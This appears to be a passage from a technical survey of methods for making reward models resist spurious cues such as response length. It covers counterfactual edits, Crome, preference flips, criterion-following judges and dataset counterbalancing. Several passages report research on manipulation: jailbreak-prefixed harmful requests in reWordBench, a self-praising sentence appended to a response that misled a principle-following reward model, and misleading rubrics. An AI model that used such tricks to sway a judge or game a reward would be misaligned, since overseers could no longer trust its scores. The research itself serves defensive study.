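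The same workers edited the test reviews and the training reviews, so part of that gain may come from familiarity with their editing. Results on text from other sources are better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues compared two training sets of 3,400 reviews, one in which half the reviews were edited and one with only originals. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews and 82.9% on Twitter posts when trained on the half-edited set, compared with 80.0% and 79.3% when trained on the originals. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, but this did little harm because the workers had turned positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive, so traces of editing did not reveal the label.

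The SNLI edits also weakened the hypothesis-only shortcut. A model given only the hypothesis scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 ordinary examples and 44.0% after training on a set of the same size that included the edits. Three of the five versions of each example share a hypothesis but have different labels, so the hypothesis alone does not determine the label.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of edit for testing. A contrast set is a group of close variants of one test example, usually with a different correct answer from the original. In one task, a model must decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The original sentence describes two chow dogs face to face, and changing "two" to "three" or "chow dogs" to "cats" makes it false. A model counts as consistent on a set only if it gets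 the original and every variant right.

On this photograph task, a leading model scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the variants, and it was consistent on only 30.1% of the sets. A grammar parser that scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark was consistent on 17.3% of sets about what a prepositional phrase attaches to. It had apparently learned which word usually takes the preposition and ignored the rest of the phrase. The variants were not much harder for people. The researchers scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the variants, though their score fell by 6.8 points on one reading task.

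Training edits and test edits need to stay separate. Gardner and colleagues did not provide matching edits for training, since a model could learn simple rules from the edits themselves. They wanted the dataset's creators to write the variants, at one to three minutes each for most tasks, without using a model, so that the sets would not just collect one model's mistakes. A contrast set can show that a model fails but not that it succeeds, because nobody can write every variant near an example. A developer who trains a reward model on edited pairs should test it on different kinds of edits by different editors, because high accuracy on held-out pairs from the same editing process could come from learning patterns in how those edits were made.

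### Edits that cover too little

Training on counterfactual edits does not always generalize better than training on an equal amount of ordinary data. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained the language model RoBERTa on three datasets: the 8,300 original and edited examples from Kaushik and colleagues, 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and the 1,700 originals alone. On MultiNLI, the set with edits gave better results than the 1,700 originals but no better results than the ordinary set of the same size. All the models scored below 3% on examples like those in HANS, so the edits had not removed the word-overlap shortcut either.

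The model trained on edited data did worse than either of the others on a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the meaning. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction already in the original examples. Minimal edits also repeat most of the original text, and the edited set had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary one. Huang and colleagues saw no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if an edit takes as long as writing a new example.

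Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, traced the problem to intended features that nobody edits. In their example about two children eating a pizza, a worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis, which turns an entailment into a contradiction. The words "two children" now appear under both labels, so a simple classifier learns to ignore them, just as it learns to ignore "horror" in a film review. It then fails when someone changes "two" to "three". The edit removes the signal from every unedited feature, spurious or not.

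A proof for a linear model shows that if the edits change every intended feature, the model learns to ignore the spurious ones without anyone naming them. If the edits change only some intended features, the model cannot distinguish the unedited ones from spurious features. In a simple case with equally informative intended and spurious features, training with partial edits gives a larger error than training without edits unless the edited features carry at least about 77% of the intended signal, measured by squared means.

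Preference pairs work slightly differently because both responses share the unedited feature, so the pair does not directly change that feature's weight. But the indirect effect remains. The second feature in the table above could be completeness, an intended feature, instead of length. With the same averages, accuracy-only contrast pairs would still reduce its weight to zero at the same 25% share, because the calculation does not depend on whether the feature is spurious.

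Joshi and He then sorted real edits by type and trained on one type at a time. A model trained on 700 SNLI examples and 700 edits that only inserted words reached 79.3% accuracy on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. But its accuracy was lower on word replacements (67.8%, down from 75.2%) and on changes of negation (55.0%, down from 69.3%). Results were better on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, where training on word replacements improved accuracy on every other type tested. Edits made up only about 7% of the BoolQ training data, compared with half for SNLI, so the ordinary examples may have kept the model using the other features.

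In a further experiment, accuracy on MultiNLI rose when the number of edit types increased and the size of the training set stayed fixed. This suggests that, alongside many ordinary pairs, a preference dataset needs edits to facts, reasoning, relevance, completeness and safety, because training on a thousand swapped dates would mostly teach a model to check dates.

### Crome: edits written by a language model

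Language models make rewrites much cheaper. Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents for each human revision, whereas Google DeepMind's Crome system produced about 600,000 rewrites for roughly $120. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes Crome as a way to train reward models without a list of the spurious features they might exploit. Crome starts from UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs.

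For each pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the question and both answers and names five attributes that should decide quality, such as accuracy or completeness, along with concrete elements that raise or lower each one. Then, one attribute at a time, it improves the rejected answer and damages the preferred answer, with instructions to preserve everything else. This gives ten rewrites per pair. Each improved version is ranked above the rejected answer it came from, and the preferred answer is ranked above each of its damaged versions. Before filtering, the rewrite is therefore the better response in half of the new pairs. A language model is then prompted to reject any rewrite that didn't change the target attribute much or that also changed another attribute.

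Crome also builds neutral pairs. It takes two answers to one question, original or rewritten, attaches an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. In one example, two summaries of a Renaissance comedy appear under a question about computer cables. Neither summary helps, so any difference between their scores must come from features unrelated to the question. For a score difference $\Delta$, the tie loss is

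$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is lowest at $\Delta = 0$. Training adds this to the usual preference loss with equal weight. (The paper's formula subtracts it, which would push the scores apart and is presumably a misprint.)

Finally, a baseline reward model trained on the original data filters the new pairs. Crome keeps an edited pair only if the baseline gives the correct answer less than an 80% chance of winning. It keeps a tie only if the baseline gives one side more than a 70% chance. The raw collection is about 21 times the size of the original dataset, and checking and filtering reduce it to about 3.5 times the original size.

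Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a reward model trained on the original pairs and with RRM, Liu and colleagues' method, which adds responses from other prompts. The table gives the percentage accuracy of models built on Gemma 2 9B. RewardBench is a general test of reward models, and reWordBench alters RewardBench's examples in ways such as paraphrasing them or adding typos.

| Test | Original pairs only | RRM | Crome |
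|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, pairwise model | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, pointwise model | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| reWordBench, pairwise model | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| reWordBench, pointwise model | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| Held-out UltraFeedback, pairwise model | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

Crome gains nothing on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, as one would expect if it removes cues that still work there. Most of its lead on RewardBench comes from safety questions (12.4 points over RRM for the pairwise model) and reasoning (7.1 points). RRM stayed at 82.6% with 50% more training examples, so more data does not explain the lead. Crome also does more than copy Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that writes the edits. Gemini scored 85.0% when it judged the pairs itself, below the reward model trained on its rewrites, although that reward model had also learned from UltraFeedback's labels.

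In the detailed comparison on reWordBench, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 changes, and its average lead across all 23 was 9.1 points. Much of that lead came from four changes that put a jailbreak prompt, text designed to get around a model's safety training, before a harmful request. Crome led by 50.7, 50.1, 28.0 and 1.8 points on these, and by an average of about 4 points across the other 19. It did 31.1 points worse than RRM when the test appended the losing code to the winning code and vice versa.

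The quality of the rewrites also matters. When the smaller Gemma 3 27B named the attributes and wrote the edits, the pairwise model scored 67.9% on reWordBench and 85.2% on RewardBench. It still beat RRM, but only by about 3 points on each.

Crome's better scores on comparisons carried over to best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N candidate answers and the reward model picks one. With 4 candidates, GPT-4 rated Crome's pick higher than the ordinary reward model's on 28% of prompts and lower on 14%, with ties on the rest. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45% and 22%. Crome also picked correct solutions to school mathematics problems more often.

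When Crome selected answers to harmful prompts from 32 candidates, attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the ordinary reward model and 41.7% for RRM. With 2 candidates, Crome's rate was 32.2%. Selecting from more candidates made the answers less safe under all three reward models, so Crome only reduced the problem.

### Does Crome avoid naming the spurious features?

Crome never asks anyone to list spurious features, but its edits change them. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the neutral pairs to correct it. They print one complete set of rewrites, for a question that asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The preferred answer has about 135 words and the rejected one about 64. Counting the words in each rewrite gives:

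| Attribute | Damaged version of the 135-word answer | Improved version of the 64-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 123 | 96 |
| Completeness | 55 | 107 |
| Clarity | 100 | 90 |
| Format | 132 | 69 |
| Conciseness | 218 | 55 (failed the check) |

Nine of the ten rewrites passed the check, and in eight of those nine pairs the better response is also the longer one, so a model that only counted words would judge those eight correctly. This is a single example, but the cause is general, since the easiest way to improve or damage an answer is to add or delete an explanation.

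The check also missed that the edit to reduce conciseness made the response less accurate. The edited version says that cleared land reflects less sunlight, then adds a sentence saying the opposite, that sunlight is reflected back once the trees are gone. Length is easy to measure, so a program that counts words would check it more reliably than another prompt.

The baseline filter may undo some of the bias towards longer answers. A baseline that favours long answers will be confidently right on pairs where the longer answer wins, so the filter will tend to discard those pairs and keep the ones where the shorter answer wins. The size of this effect depends on the baseline, and could be measured by counting the pairs with longer winners that remain after filtering.

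The neutral pairs only partly correct the tilt. Showing the same two answers under an unrelated question teaches the model that length should not raise the score when both answers are irrelevant. But a model can score every such pair as a tie by rewarding length only when an answer fits the question. The paper describes this kind of outcome, in which the model learns to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. Most comparisons in actual use are between two relevant answers, so the model would still reward bullet points in most of them.

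Srivastava and colleagues tried other neutral pairs that keep the original question. One kind pairs an answer with its own paraphrase and labels the two a tie. Another rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style, then labels the rewrite and the preferred answer a tie. The table shows each variant's lead over RRM in percentage points. Chat-Hard is RewardBench's set of more difficult chat comparisons.

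| Training pairs added | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Edited pairs and unrelated-question ties | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Edited pairs and paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Edited pairs and content-matched ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Edited pairs and both unrelated-question and content-matched ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

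The unrelated-question ties improve Chat-Hard by 7.7 points over edited pairs alone, perhaps because they make the model check whether an answer fits the question. On reWordBench, which is meant to measure robustness to irrelevant changes, they do slightly worse than no ties, and the content-matched ties do best. This fits the idea that a tie under the original question is harder to satisfy with a shortcut, even though a language model can only approximately match the content of one answer to another.

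The theory behind Crome has the same weak point. The first version of the paper, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), included a theorem that the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. That would make it unnecessary to list those features. But the theorem assumes that changing an intended attribute never changes a spurious one, and a figure in the same version mentions length changing with clarity. The 2026 version omits the theorem.

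Measurements of length bias in the finished models conflict. On 761 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter, Crome scored 83.2%, RRM 67.7% and the ordinary reward model 63.5%. Crome's accuracy was almost the same when the gap was at least 20 tokens, so it was not simply following length. However, refusals of harmful requests tend to be short, so some of Crome's lead may come from its advantage on safety questions.

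Srivastava and colleagues used each reward model to label responses for DPO, then ran the trained language models on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The average answer length was 3,572 with the ordinary reward model and 3,445 with Crome, a reduction of about 4%. ODIN, which names length as a spurious feature and gives it a separate score, reduced the average far more, to 1,866. Crome had the best length-adjusted win rate, 59.9% against 52.4% for the ordinary reward model and 41.5% for ODIN, so its longer answers may well have been worth reading.

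Crome also replaces one list with another, since a person or a model still has to decide which attributes count as quality. For the global warming question, Gemini's list reasonably included format and conciseness because the user had asked for a table, but on a different question those attributes might have little to do with quality. Across 50 questions, an average of about 3.6 of Gemini's 5 attributes also appeared on Gemma 3 27B's list. The choice of language model therefore affects which attributes the reward model learns to score highly. Joshi and He's results suggest that an intended feature missing from the list may lose weight along with the spurious ones.

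## Reversing the preference by changing the prompt or the criterion

Crome's edits often changed the length of an answer along with its quality. A polarity flip avoids this by keeping the same two responses and changing the prompt or criterion so that the preference reverses. The training data includes both versions, so each response wins once and loses once, and no property of the responses alone can predict the winner.

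Suppose a user wants to decline a meeting, and the two candidate replies are "I regret that I am unable to attend on Friday" and "Sorry, can't make it Friday!" The first is the right choice under the criterion "prefer the more formal reply", and the second is right under "prefer the less formal reply". The first reply has twice as many words, so always choosing the longer reply, or always the shorter, gives the right answer under only one of the criteria.

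### What the flip does to the loss

Let $m$ be the margin in favour of the first reply. A model that ignores the criterion has the same $m$ both times. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ when the first reply wins and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ when the second wins, so its mean loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The two probabilities $\sigma(m)$ and $\sigma(-m)$ add up to 1, so their product is at most ¼. The mean loss is therefore at least $-\tfrac12\ln\tfrac14 = \ln 2$, or about 0.69, with equality only when $m = 0$. The mean loss is the same expression as Crome's tie loss, so a model that ignores the criterion incurs the same loss on a flipped pair as it would on a tie.

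A similar argument covers models that use the criterion but also have a shortcut. Split the margin into a part $a$ that stays the same under both criteria and a part $b$ that changes sign, so that the margins are $a+b$ and $a-b$. With $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$, the mean loss is

$$\tfrac12\big[\ell(b+a) + \ell(b-a)\big] \;\ge\; \ell(b)$$

because $\ell$ is convex. Any general liking for length, politeness or the style of a particular language model belongs to $a$, and it can only raise the loss on flipped pairs. Nobody has to list these features first. The table gives the figures for the two replies, with margins measured in favour of the formal one.

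| Model | Margin when formal should win | Margin when informal should win | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards length only | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Scores both replies equally | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Follows the criterion but leans towards length | 3 | −1 | 0.18 |
| Follows the criterion only | 2 | −2 | 0.13 |

The length-only rule, which reached a loss of 0.50 on ordinary pairs, does worse than guessing here. The argument also holds for DPO, as long as the margin comes from the log-ratios under each prompt. If the formal reply is always in slot A, a pairwise model can answer "A" for "more" and "B" for "less" without reading either reply. Swapping the order of the replies prevents this, and the same bound applies to these swaps.

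Most datasets will mix flips with ordinary pairs, and the linear approximation from the earlier sections roughly estimates the effect. Suppose the winner of each flipped pair leads by 1 in quality, meaning how well a response fits the request, and the two responses differ by 1 in length. Replacing 25% of the ordinary pairs with flips lowers the weight on length from 0.56 to zero, as contrast pairs did. At 50% the weight is −0.12, compared with −0.29 for contrast pairs. Flips overcorrect less because their responses differ in length, which gives the model direct evidence that length does not matter.

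This calculation assumes that the model scores every prompt the same way. If only the flipped pairs have a line stating a criterion, a model can follow the criterion when there is one and count words otherwise. Some flipped pairs should therefore have prompts that look like ordinary requests.

### Paired images and paired instructions

Research on answering questions about images used the same idea years earlier. In the original VQA dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and a model that always answered "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) tried to find a second image for every question. Crowd workers chose from the 24 images most similar to the first, picking one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model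 that reads only the question gives the same answer for both images, so it must get at least one wrong.

Balancing "yes" and "no" answers across the whole dataset would not have worked, because it could leave each kind of question as predictable as before. The answer was "yes" for 98% of questions starting "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those starting "Is the man standing".

The strongest model that Goyal and colleagues tested scored 60.4% on the original data and 54.2% on the paired data. Retraining on a paired set of the original size raised the paired-data score to 56.1%, and retraining on the full paired set, about twice as large, raised it to 59.1%. A model given only the question scored 48.2% on the original data and 43.0% on the paired data after training on the full paired set. Access to the image therefore added about 12 points on the original data and about 16 points on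 the paired data after full paired training.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, applied a similar test to reward models. Their benchmark, Contrast Instructions, contains pairs of similar instructions that need different responses, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. A reward model should score "Random Access Memory" above the ROM answer for the first question and below it for the second. They found the pairs automatically in four datasets by searching for instructions with similar but not nearly identical vector representations.

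Reward models based on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA chose the right response for an instruction 53.6% of the time and the right instruction for a response 49.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a sample of 100 examples, the majority vote of three of the researchers was right 82.8% and 81.7% of the time on the same two tasks. The reward models averaged 75.6% on the ordinary test sets of the same four datasets, so a model can do fairly well on ordinary comparisons while matching responses to instructions only about as well as guessing. They did especially poorly on the summary dataset, scoring only 47.7%, even though names can be enough to match a summary to its article. In one example, the two articles are about different people and each summary names the right person.

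An earlier version of the paper, *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023), gives results for reward models trained on examples in the Contrast Instructions format. These models chose the right response 64.2% of the time and the right instruction 62.9%. Their accuracy on the ordinary tests rose only to 76.6%, so those tests showed neither the original fault nor most of the improvement. Familiarity with the format probably explains part of the gain, but the benefit carried over to a chatbot. Shen and colleagues trained one chatbot with a standard reward model and another with one trained on contrast examples. Raters preferred the second chatbot's answers in 42.2% of comparisons and the first's in 31.1%. They found the second's answers more useful but hardly more factual.

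### Switch words and matching words

The bound applies only to the part of the margin that stays the same when the criterion changes. A model can avoid it by keeping a shortcut and reversing it whenever the prompt contains a particular word. Suppose the longer reply is also the more formal one in 80% of pairs. The rule "choose the longer reply, or the shorter one if the prompt contains *less*" is right 80% of the time under both criteria. Its loss can fall to 0.50, the same as word counting on ordinary pairs. Length now contributes to $b$ instead of $a$, and the flip does not remove it from $b$.

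Adding pairs in which the more formal reply is shorter weakens this rule, as the next section explains. Another remedy is to reverse the preference by using two positive criteria that favor different responses, instead of adding a negation word.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, used GPT-4 Turbo to generate Reasonable Preference Reversal, a dataset in which changing the criterion reverses which of two responses is preferred. One example is a prompt for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response that covers nutritional facts and history is better under the first criterion, and the response that covers economic impact is better under the second. Another version of the dataset replaces the criteria with scenarios, such as a student preparing for a nutrition class or a business competition. The dataset has 10,167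 paired samples for training and 1,000 for testing. In a check of 100 samples from each version, people agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

Pitis and colleagues then trained a Mistral reward model on these reversals and some ordinary UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives percentage accuracy. Multifaceted Bench, from another research group, varies the context through system prompts, which are the background instructions that developers give a model.

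| Model | Criteria hidden | Criteria shown | Scenarios shown | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, before | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| Mistral reward model, after | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |
| Prometheus-2 | 50.3 | 79.9 | 67.5 | 64.4 |

Every model scores at chance when the criteria are hidden, as the design requires. The gain of almost 11 points on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence than the near-perfect scores on the reversal test, because Multifaceted Bench's contexts have a different style and origin.

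Prometheus-2 was trained on data like Preference Bench, a test in which every comparison has a stated criterion but the same response would usually win without it. It scored 95.0% on that test with the criteria hidden and 95.1% with them shown. Pitis and colleagues then replaced the criteria with an instruction to favour nonsense and rate at random, which should have reduced agreement with the original labels to 50%. Prometheus-2 still matched the original labels 87.6% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the model trained on reversals. The two models differ in other ways too, but this is what one would expect if a model learns to use a criterion only when the criterion changes the answer.

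Positive criteria have their own shortcut, since a model could choose the winner by matching words between the criterion and the response, much as BERT did on HANS. In the pizza example, "nutritional" appears in the first criterion and the response that suits it, and "economic" appears in the second criterion and its response. The scenarios are longer and less direct, but they repeat some of the same words. A designer can counter this by paraphrasing the criterion so that it shares few words with the right response, and by adding losing responses that mention the topic without dealing with it.

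Other ways of writing opposite criteria can fail because the two criteria are not really opposed. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) built an early reward model that follows written principles. A language model first judged pairs of responses under one principle at a time. Each training example then combined several principles, some randomly replaced with negative versions, and took its label from the principle with the strongest preference. A pair could therefore get either label, but it was not guaranteed to appear with both.

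SALMON's negative principles were whole sentences, which makes a single negation word less useful as a shortcut. However, the negative version of "Concise" required the response to avoid addressing the task directly. A short, evasive answer meets that requirement and a long, thorough one does not, so this reversal would do little to remove a length preference. Neither SALMON nor the work on preference reversal compares training with and without negation words, so the size of the benefit from avoiding them is unknown.

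### Criteria the model has not seen

A model may learn to handle formality, tone and detail one by one without learning to read criteria in general. To detect this, a developer has to test it on criteria that never appear in training. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, trained a model on 150 of them, and used the other 50 for a benchmark called RABench. The model reads a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, and reasons in writing before it scores and ranks them. Four large language models supplied the rankings for training and testing, and two people checked each test ranking.

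RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of RABench's pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from, and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. So the training carries over to new principles, but RABench is not a strict reversal test. Ten language models wrote its responses, all trying to follow the principle, so the stronger writers probably did better whatever the principle was. A version of RewardAnything trained and tested without any principles still scored 67.4%, whereas it would have scored 50% on a strict reversal test. Using the principles therefore raised accuracy by 14.5 percentage points.

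The training method also mattered. RewardAnything learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for rankings close to the reference. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data gave only 62.3%, below the model's score before training. Yu and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model memorised its examples. If so, varied criteria help only when training encourages the model to learn what the criteria have in common.

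Content moderation is harder because a criterion can be a long policy in which one clause decides the case. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to judge whether a text breaks a written policy. They gave the same text opposite labels under different policies, a method they call Contradictory Example Training. For each of seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, they started from a moderate policy and wrote four stricter or looser ones with different wording. For some subjects, they made further versions by removing only one item from a policy, such as one protected group.

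Varying the wording of a policy makes it harder for a model to rely on particular phrases. But if the policies differ only in strictness, the model could estimate how severe a text is and how strict the policy seems overall, then compare the two. This shortcut fails when one protected group is removed from the policy, because that reverses the label on texts about the group while hardly changing the overall strictness.

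The policies also have to be precise. If a policy only bans "offensive content about protected groups", a model can rely on its own idea of what is offensive and still be right. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore had a language model reword each policy, labelled texts under both wordings, and examined the disagreements. They revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are real violations with the share of violations that the labeller catches.)

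They tested the finished model on texts and policy versions that it had not seen, and compared its F1 scores with those of GPT-4o, a far larger general model:

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside dataset (Ethos) | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

The new policy versions were variations on subjects from training, so Ethos is probably the better test of an unfamiliar criterion. CoPE only matches GPT-4o on Ethos, though that is still a good result for a model of its size. Chakrabarti and colleagues do not know why harassment was harder. They also did not train a comparison model on consistent policies, so it is unknown how much of CoPE's performance comes from the contradictions.

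### Preferences with no natural opposite

Some preferences are hard to reverse. Few users ask for a less accurate answer, for example. Crowd workers on the VQA dataset had a similar difficulty. For 22% of the questions, they found no second image that would change the answer, partly because hardly any photographs show a banana that is not yellow.

If one direction is rare, the flip loses much of its force. Suppose the usual winner, which the model can recognise by its length, wins in a share $q$ of the showings. A model that ignores the criterion does best by giving that response a probability of $q$, and its mean loss is then

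$$-q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

A model that ignores the prompt and criterion can get its average log loss no lower than 0.69 when a pair's labels are split evenly between the two responses. When the fraction $q$ favoring one response is 0.9, the model can reach 0.33 and be right 90% of the time. Each pair therefore needs equal weight in both directions, even if one direction rarely occurs in use.

Pitis and colleagues also tested reward models on an unnatural criterion by telling them that the user wanted bad examples, so poor responses should get higher ratings. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two chatbots, the model trained on reversals agreed with people's choices 77.2% of the time with no criterion and 51.8% of the time when told to prefer bad answers. A complete reversal would have lowered agreement to about 23%. On Preference Bench,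 the model's agreement fell from 91.3% to 29.3%, while a complete reversal would have lowered it to about 9%.

This was still an improvement, because before the training the same reward model's preferences matched the original choices 64.8% and 50.5% of the time under the "bad examples" instruction. Learning to choose between two good qualities seems to carry over only partly to preferring a bad answer on request. A dataset without negation may therefore leave the model weak at negation, so some flips should include it.

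A designer can also look for a realistic reason to want the response that is usually rejected. For example, a teacher writing a multiple-choice quiz needs plausible wrong options, so a fluent false statement should be preferred to the correct one. Asking for these options is more natural than saying "Prefer the less accurate answer." The prompt needs no negation word, and the people who check the labels can understand both the usual preference and the reversed one.

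### Does following criteria make a model easier to mislead?

A model that follows any stated criterion will presumably follow a harmful one too, so a bad principle can bring back the preference for length that a good one suppresses. Yu and colleagues tested RewardAnything on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that compares plain correct responses with wrong ones that are more detailed or better formatted. The model scored 82.5% under a principle of considering only correctness, and notably less under one that gave length and correctness equal importance. Another of their principles was to prefer long responses and ignore accuracy.

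This is a fault only if the wrong person can supply the criterion. In SALMON, Sun and colleagues added a misleading sentence to an ordinary helpfulness test, in which the response praised itself as helpful, accurate and safe. The scores suggest that they added it to the worse response. Their reward model, given principles about helpfulness, scored 17.3% on this test, while a plain reward model that did not read principles scored 56.3%. On the ordinary test, the two had scored almost the same, at 72.1% and 71.8%.

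The reward model may have learned its preference for the added praise from its labels. The language model that labelled SALMON's training data had the same preference, and scored 20.0% when Sun and colleagues prompted it to choose the more helpful response itself. Learning to follow principles is another possible cause, since the added sentence claims the qualities that the principles ask for.

A principle against the AI commenting on its own response raised the score to 89.8%. The model scored only 69.8% with this principle on the ordinary test, so it was probably treating the praise as a sign of the worse response. Someone also had to notice the trick and name it for the fix to work.

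Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, studied a less deliberate source of bad criteria, the rubrics that another model writes for some judges. A rubric here is a checklist of questions about the responses, written for each prompt. They took 300 hard examples from RM-Bench that had both a good and a poor rubric, as rated by GPT-5. A judge based on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one. For a judge based on Tulu 3, a weaker model, the figures were 50.3%, 58.5% and 39.6%. Part of the gap comes from the selection of rubrics, because GPT-5 rated them partly on how well they separated the right response from the wrong one. Even so, the judges had trained only on ordinary preference pairs, so a model doesn't need special training in following criteria to be misled by bad ones.

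C2 is their method for teaching a judge when to disregard a rubric. It needs only ordinary preference pairs and works as follows:

1. A base model writes 16 rubrics for each pair.
2. The same model judges the pair without a rubric and then with each one. Its margin here is the log-probability of the correct choice minus that of the wrong choice.
3. A rubric counts as helpful if it makes the margin positive and larger than it was without a rubric. It counts as misleading if it makes the margin negative and lower than before.
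4. The strongest rubric of each kind goes into the training data. One model learns to write rubrics like the helpful ones.
5. The judge learns to say whether a rubric is helpful or misleading and then to choose the better response. In use, if it calls a rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without one.

Kawabata and Sugawara then lowered the share of good rubrics in the 300 examples from 90% to 10%. The ordinary Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. Leaving misleading rubrics out of training hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method. Across three benchmarks, it reduced the Qwen3 version's average from 83.5% to 80.7% and the Tulu 3 version's from 64.5% to 60.9%. The weaker Tulu 3 judge may have become too quick to reject rubrics, since it did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when 90% of the rubrics were good.

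In a polarity flip, a new criterion changes which response should win, whereas in C2's training pairs the rubric changes but the winner stays the same, so the judge learns to resist the change. A model trained on both could learn contradictory lessons from similar text unless it can tell where the text came from. A user who asks for the less formal reply has the authority to reverse the preference, but a rubric written by another model is only advice, and a claim inside a response has no authority. The training data can make this distinction explicit by putting the same sentence in different places. "The less formal reply is better" should reverse the label when it is part of the user's request and leave it unchanged when it appears at the end of one of the replies.

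## Balancing a known cue against the label

Hardly anyone asks for a less accurate answer, so flips alone can't protect a preference for accuracy from shortcuts. Counterbalancing leaves the preference unchanged and changes how often the preferred response has more of a known cue. The designer measures the cue in every pair, then adds or removes pairs until the response with more of the cue wins as often as it loses. This works only for cues that someone has already noticed and can measure.

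If the longer response wins 80 of 100 pairs, balancing length against the label requires adding 60 pairs won by the shorter response or removing 60 won by the longer one.

| Dataset | Longer wins | Shorter wins | Accuracy of counting words | Lowest loss from counting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 60 pairs added | 80 | 80 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 60 pairs dropped | 20 | 20 | 50% | 0.69 |

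Dropping pairs is cheap but discards 60% of the data. Adding them keeps everything, but someone has to find or write the new pairs, and these may contain a cue of their own. (Giving the 20 exceptions more weight is another option, which a later section covers.)

The designer has to balance length separately for each size of gap, so that the longer response wins half the time at every size. Suppose the longer response wins half of all pairs, but is 200 words longer whenever it wins and only 10 words longer whenever it loses. The rule "choose the longer response if the gap is over 100 words, otherwise the shorter" then picks the winner in every pair.

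### Imbalance within a topic

A dataset can also be balanced as a whole and unbalanced in its parts:

| Topic | Longer wins | Shorter wins |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 20 |
| Chat | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 80 | 80 |

Length alone doesn't predict the label here. But a model can detect whether a prompt is about code, and the rule "longer for code, shorter for chat" is right on 120 of the 160 pairs. A model that learns this rule can reach a loss of 0.56, compared with 0.69 for guessing. To remove the shortcut, the designer has to balance length against the label within each topic, either by dropping 40 pairs from each topic (leaving 80 in total) or by adding 40 to each (making 240).

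### How balancing can teach a model to dislike length

Balancing length against the label can also create a preference that the original data did not contain. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs. In 60 of them, the longer response has better content and wins for that reason. In the other 40, the content is equally good, and the longer response wins 20 times. The longer response wins 80% of all pairs, but length makes no difference when the content is equally good. The table shows three ways of balancing this dataset.

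| Dataset | Longer has better content and wins | Equal content, longer wins | Equal content, shorter wins | Shorter has better content and wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Drop 60 pairs won by the longer, at random | 15 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
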